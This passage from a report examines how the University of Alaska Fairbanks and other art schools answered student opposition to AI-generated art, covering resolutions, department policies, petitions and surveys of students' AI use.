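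Leaving the decision to teachers is reasonable, since a drawing class and a digital media class need different rules. But it gives few options to a student who disagrees with the teacher, whether the student objects to AI or wants to use it in a class that bans it. Granger dropped his scriptwriting class over the professor's enthusiasm for AI. He didn't say that the professor required students to use it, and Hahn's article doesn't include the professor's side.

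The university was already discussing AI before the protest, and people there were trying to organize the loose set of rules that Granger objected to. Its communication department had adopted an official AI policy, according to The Northern Light's *Faculty Alliance thought leaders forum focuses on artificial intelligence*. *The Steambath Porch* reported that the Fairbanks campus hosted the first statewide AI symposium in September 2025, where teachers from across the University of Alaska system met representatives of Amazon, Google and Grammarly. A University of Alaska faculty agenda from that autumn describes the system's AI resources as "scattered".

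### What the student senate passed

The ASUAF senators drafted their resolution after Granger spoke to them on 20 January and passed it the same evening. It urged the art department to "consider implementing stricter policies" on AI-generated artwork, Wasilewski reported in The Sun Star. Bonnie Brennan, the senate's chair, said the resolution was meant to prompt discussion and consensus, not to change policy by itself. The senators had little time to work on the wording, since the meeting lasted about two hours and also covered sign language interpreters, promotional items and the budget.

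Other accounts made the resolution sound tougher. In her article on the arraignment, Hahn called it a resolution "against the use of AI art" and said it passed unanimously. In her radio interview, she said the student government had proposed "to ban AI art in the department". None of these reports quotes the resolution's text. ASUAF's *Recorded meetings, agendas and minutes* explains that the senate publishes agendas in advance, so they are unlikely to include a resolution that senators wrote during the meeting. Wasilewski's account is the most reliable because he was reporting on the meeting itself and quoted the chair on the resolution's purpose.

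The department could comply with a request to "consider" stricter rules without adopting any. Students at the University of New South Wales in Australia had made more definite demands. In an August 2025 motion, their representative council called on the university to stop offering a course named "Generative AI for Artists" and to review the ethical and environmental effects of the technology. chadwickdraws (2025), who organised a petition against the course, welcomed the motion in *DART2252/Gen AI Update* but doubted that it would stop the university from adopting AI more widely.

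The Fairbanks resolution was also narrower than Granger wanted. He had asked for stronger policies across the College of Liberal Arts, but the senators addressed only the art department. That department probably does not control a film professor's scriptwriting class, so even a strict new art policy might not have changed the class he complained about.

### A policy without a ban

In a three-paragraph statement, the UAF Department of Art affirms students' right to explore and critically engage with the world, which now includes AI. It accepts the concern that AI is "extractive and exploitative", and distinguishes images that use AI as "a shortcut to outsource creative thought and effort" from New Media Art, in which artists work with new technologies and often make art about them. The department describes the gallery as "an intentionally experimental space" and promises to support students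 who take part in good faith.

The department clearly prefers art that examines AI to art that uses it as a shortcut, but its policy doesn't prohibit the shortcut. The department also doesn't require students to label AI work, and it names no one to decide which kind a picture is. A teacher can presumably still ban AI from an assignment, because nothing in the policy prevents it.

The two categories also leave out a good deal of art. A student who generates a mountain landscape in a minute to meet a deadline is taking a shortcut, and one who feeds a generator old family photographs to show what it gets wrong about them is examining AI. But a third student might spend months making landscapes with AI because they like how the landscapes look. That student is doing neither, and the policy gives a teacher little help in judging the work.

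The department defends its openness by arguing that people have often resisted new methods of making art before accepting them. This is true of photography, but it doesn't show that every method people resist deserves acceptance. It also doesn't address the complaint that companies use artists' pictures without permission. A new kind of paint doesn't depend on other painters' work in that way. The department does acknowledge this complaint in the same paragraph, and calls for "serious engagement, not simplification".

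The department also writes that students who work in good faith "deserve protection, support, and thoughtful feedback, not censorship or silencing", but it doesn't explain what protection means in practice, such as having staff in the gallery during opening hours or helping students remake damaged work. Still, the statement makes it hard for the department to remove a future AI exhibit merely because other students dislike it.

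### Whether the protest caused the policy

The policy doesn't mention Granger, Dwyer or the student senate, but some of its wording closely fits the events of January. It refers to a concern "that has been voiced", and it discusses the gallery and the silencing of students, which an ordinary classroom policy on AI would have little reason to do. Hahn said in her January interview that the department was working on a statement while the student government pursued its resolution, which means the department was drafting within weeks of the protest.

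Other evidence suggests the protest played a smaller role. The policy's heading reads "Updated February 2026", so there was probably an earlier version, and the university had been working on AI rules since at least the previous year. Most likely, the department would have needed an AI policy anyway, but the protest sped it up and led to the paragraph about the gallery. Comparing the policy with the earlier version would settle much of this, but no such version seems to be online.

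If this is right, Granger did get the department to look at its policy. But he wanted AI pictures kept away from the other work in the gallery, and the department instead defended students' right to experiment there. The resolution may also have contributed, but Hahn's account doesn't show that it came before the department started writing.

### The letter from 40 artists

Opposition also came from outside Alaska. In the petition *No GenAI in Arts Education*, started on 6 March, Eza (2026) reports that 40 prominent artists, writers, editors, publishers and educators had recently sent the university an open letter condemning the promotion of AI in the College of Liberal Arts. Eza asks supporters to sign the petition to show other American schools that the public doesn't want AI in arts education.

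The petition is the only known public evidence of the letter. It doesn't reproduce the text or name the senders, and no reply from the university has been found. The Sun Star's list of news stories from the following months doesn't mention the letter. The letter may well have existed, since Eza gives specific details about who sent it and to whom, but a campaigner's summary is weak evidence of what it said. "Promotion" would be a fair word for what Granger described in his scriptwriting class, but it poorly describes a policy that left the decision to each teacher.

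The petition attracted little support. It seems to have had 40 signatures by May 2026, the same as the number of people behind the letter. The comics artist Jerry Ordway was among the recent signers. Far more people had heard about the eaten pictures, but most of that attention didn't turn into organised pressure on the university.

The college also had more urgent problems. The Sun Star reported that it was looking for a new dean that spring and had a deficit of about $700,000, and that teachers blamed the tight budget for larger classes.

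### The university system drafts a rule

The next changes came from a higher level of the university and concerned AI in general. According to University of Alaska faculty notes from spring 2026, a planned AI survey would not go out that semester because the ethics review was unfinished, and teachers would get 15 minutes in a presentation on AI to the regents, who govern the whole university system.

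By September, the regents were considering a draft policy that would require all three campuses to have an AI plan for students, faculty and staff, according to *University of Alaska regents consider draft AI policy*, Diep's (2026) report for the Juneau public radio station KTOO. A required plan could still leave the choice to individual teachers, so the draft was not in itself a step towards the restrictions Granger wanted. However, it was broader than the resolution in that it would cover film classes as well as art classes.

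### What other schools ask of students

Many art schools also leave most decisions to teachers. At the University of Wisconsin-Madison, syllabuses range from bans on AI to permission to use it on assignments, according to The Daily Cardinal's *AI stirs debate in UW art classrooms* (2025). Heather Schatz, who teaches an introductory art course there, went through more than 600 student papers and came to recognise AI writing by vague phrases such as "colorful palette". Detecting AI in essays about art is a different problem from deciding whether an AI picture may hang in a gallery. The article also quotes a music education student who called AI "abhorrent" and a digital media professor who saw "exciting and groundbreaking developments" in it.

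The School of the Art Institute of Chicago sends its teachers suggested wording for their syllabuses. The 2026 version prohibits AI-generated work without "advance, written permission from the instructor", according to the school's student magazine, F Newsmagazine. Teachers may use different wording, but the suggestion nudges them towards a ban with exceptions because a busy teacher can copy it.

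James Madison University in Virginia goes further by telling all teachers in its School of Art, Design, and Art History to include an AI policy. Its model text has three levels:

- Students may use AI for early brainstorming, mood boards and technical help, if they acknowledge it.
- They may not submit AI-generated images, text or code as final work unless the teacher allows it for that assignment, and they must label whatever AI contributed.
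- Passing off AI work as their own counts as academic misconduct and can cost them credit for the assignment.

The California Institute of the Arts (CalArts) relies more on trust. Its spring 2025 statement asks the community to be open about AI and document its use, but leaves the exact requirements to each course. CalArts encourages "non-punitive, creative experimentation" and gives everyone access to Google's and Adobe's tools. According to the *AI Guidelines* of the College for Creative Studies in Detroit, the college's studio art and craft programme also requires students to cite original sources, although it wasn't using AI in its teaching in 2025/26.

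A disclosure rule would have made no difference in Fairbanks, because Dwyer's wall label already credited AI and Granger objected to the use of AI, not to secrecy about it. Disclosure rules deal with deception and help teachers judge what a student did. They may also disadvantage honest students, since people tend to rate the same work lower when they know it was made with AI.

The Sequential Artists Workshop (SAW), a comics school, is the strictest of these schools. Tom Hart's *Tom's Statement on AI Use at SAW*, dated May 2026, bans AI-produced work from the year-long programme and the school's anthologies. A course on graphic novels has a "soft no". In other groups, Hart would rather students didn't use AI, and asks those who do to keep it "on the down-low". James Madison, by contrast, treats hiding AI use as misconduct.

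Hart argues that students find their voice best with their own mind and hand, and objects that AI companies trained their systems on artists' work without permission, replaced workers and used a great deal of energy. Hart says the school will stay "largely anti-AI" until at least three of five conditions are met, including fair pay for the artists whose work companies used and a stronger social safety net. But meeting all five wouldn't affect the argument about students finding their voice, because a student who generates a page still gets no practice in drawing it. Hart also admits that it is unclear what counts as AI, and asks whether a digital brush or a phone assistant that finds reference pictures does.

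| School | Main rule | Likely result for openly labelled AI work like Dwyer's |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin-Madison | Each teacher decides | Depends on the teacher |
| James Madison | Labelling, and permission for final work | Allowed if the teacher agrees |
| CalArts | Openness, with details set by each course | Probably allowed |
| Sequential Artists Workshop | No AI-produced work in the main programme or anthologies | Not allowed in either |
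| UAF art department | No ban or labelling rule | Allowed |

Most of these rules are for coursework, so the last column is only a rough guide to what could hang in a graduate show. Hart's ban on AI in anthologies is the closest to a gallery ban, because it covers work the school presents to the public. A school could reasonably be strict about a first-year drawing exercise and relaxed about an exhibition by graduate students, who have had years to learn the basics. Fairbanks came close to this arrangement, since teachers were in charge of their classes and the gallery was experimental.

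Wonkhe's *Creative students are either afraid of being caught*, an opinion piece about British universities, describes students whose teachers encourage AI in one module and forbid it in the next. A school-wide minimum, like the one at James Madison, at least ensures that students know each teacher's rule before they start.

### Protests at other art schools

In the Verge article *Art schools are being torn apart by AI*, Weatherbed (2026) discusses the Fairbanks protest alongside a smaller one at CalArts, where a student had put up posters asking for AI artists to help with a thesis. Other people reportedly altered the posters with anti-AI messages and left flyers around campus, but they didn't destroy finished work.

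CalArts students had also opposed their school's plans. An animation student started a petition against the Chanel Center for Artists and Technology, a new centre focused on AI and machine learning, and Filmmaker Magazine counted 486 signatures from students, alumni and staff. That is about 12 times as many as the petition about Fairbanks seems to have collected, perhaps because the CalArts petition was about one centre at the signers' own school. Students booed the CalArts president at graduation in May 2026, but this is poor evidence of how many opposed the centre, because the dispute also involved staff who were losing their jobs (Hyperallergic, *CalArts President Booed During Commencement Speech*, 2026).

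A CalArts spokesperson, Robin Wander, told Weatherbed that the school wants students to help shape the technology instead of "simply reacting" to it. The Pratt Institute in New York acknowledges that many AI tools exploit users' data and are trained on biased datasets, but points out that employers increasingly want people who can use them. Both are reasons to teach students about AI, but much weaker reasons to make a student who objects to it use it in an assignment.

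The closest parallel to Fairbanks is at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, where a class displayed prints made with AI. Inside Higher Ed reported that students wrote "AI Is Not Art" on the assignment description beside the prints and unpinned the corners of some so that they drooped. Gary Rozanc, who chairs the visual arts department, responded that teachers needed to "really talk and listen to students". The students did far less damage than Granger, so the department could more easily treat the episode as a disagreement about teaching. The university in Fairbanks had to deal with a student who had lost work as well as one with a complaint.

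### What surveys of art students show

Art students seem to use AI less than other students do, but many still use it. Advance HE's *What incoming students actually know about AI* reports that, among new students surveyed, 46.4% of those entering creative arts and design used generative AI, compared with 60.6% overall and 75.3% in computing. In the *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* at St. Olaf College, a small American college, about 39% of fine arts majors said they had never used it during the school year, compared with 28% of all students.

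The most detailed recent survey comes from the design school at the Politecnico di Milano in Italy. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (Broadbent, 2026) collected 280 completed questionnaires in September and October 2025 and reports the answers of the 223 students who used the English version. Of these, 71% used AI for their studies daily or weekly. Most used it to improve their writing, find information or come up with ideas. Only about a third had used it to make or edit images.

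This helps explain how AI can be widely used on a campus with very little AI art. Hahn said she didn't personally know many students besides Dwyer who made art with it. A student in Milan who asks ChatGPT to summarise a book and then draws everything by hand is a regular AI user, but doesn't make the AI art that Granger objected to in the gallery. Banning AI pictures would barely affect that student, whereas banning all AI would change the working week of most of the class.

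The Milan students were also divided about what AI was doing to them:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel that I am less creative since I started using AI" | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| "I feel that I have less ownership of my projects" | 31% | 25% | 44% |

Broadbent concludes that heavy use "does not affect the perception of project ownership or creativity". That is too strong, because nearly a third of the students felt a loss of each. The 31% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even if the 223 students had been a random sample. Students who rarely use AI may also have been less likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The students were also designers, who may be more willing to use AI than painters or potters.

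Many of them had reservations about AI similar to Granger's, though evidently some still used ChatGPT every week. About 53% said that wanting to do the work themselves discouraged them "a lot" or "a great deal" from using AI, while 46% said the same of ethical concerns and 71% of inaccuracy. When they did use AI, 86% changed what it gave them always or most of the time.

Opposition was stronger in an older survey that Weatherbed cites. In late 2023, 70% of students at the Ringling College of Art and Design in Florida felt somewhat or extremely negative about AI, and most didn't want it in the curriculum. The Milan survey asked different questions of different students, so we can't tell from the two whether opinion has softened. Not all arts students want their teachers to avoid AI. In Britain, HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) found that only 48% of students thought teaching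 staff were helping them develop AI skills for their careers, and that arts and humanities students were particularly likely to feel unsupported.

Teachers are divided too. The College Board, an American education organisation, surveyed more than 3,000 college teachers in summer 2025 and found that 45% had a negative view of AI in higher education and 34% a positive one. Those figures cover every subject. Art teachers may well be more negative, because their students are training for work that image generators already compete with.
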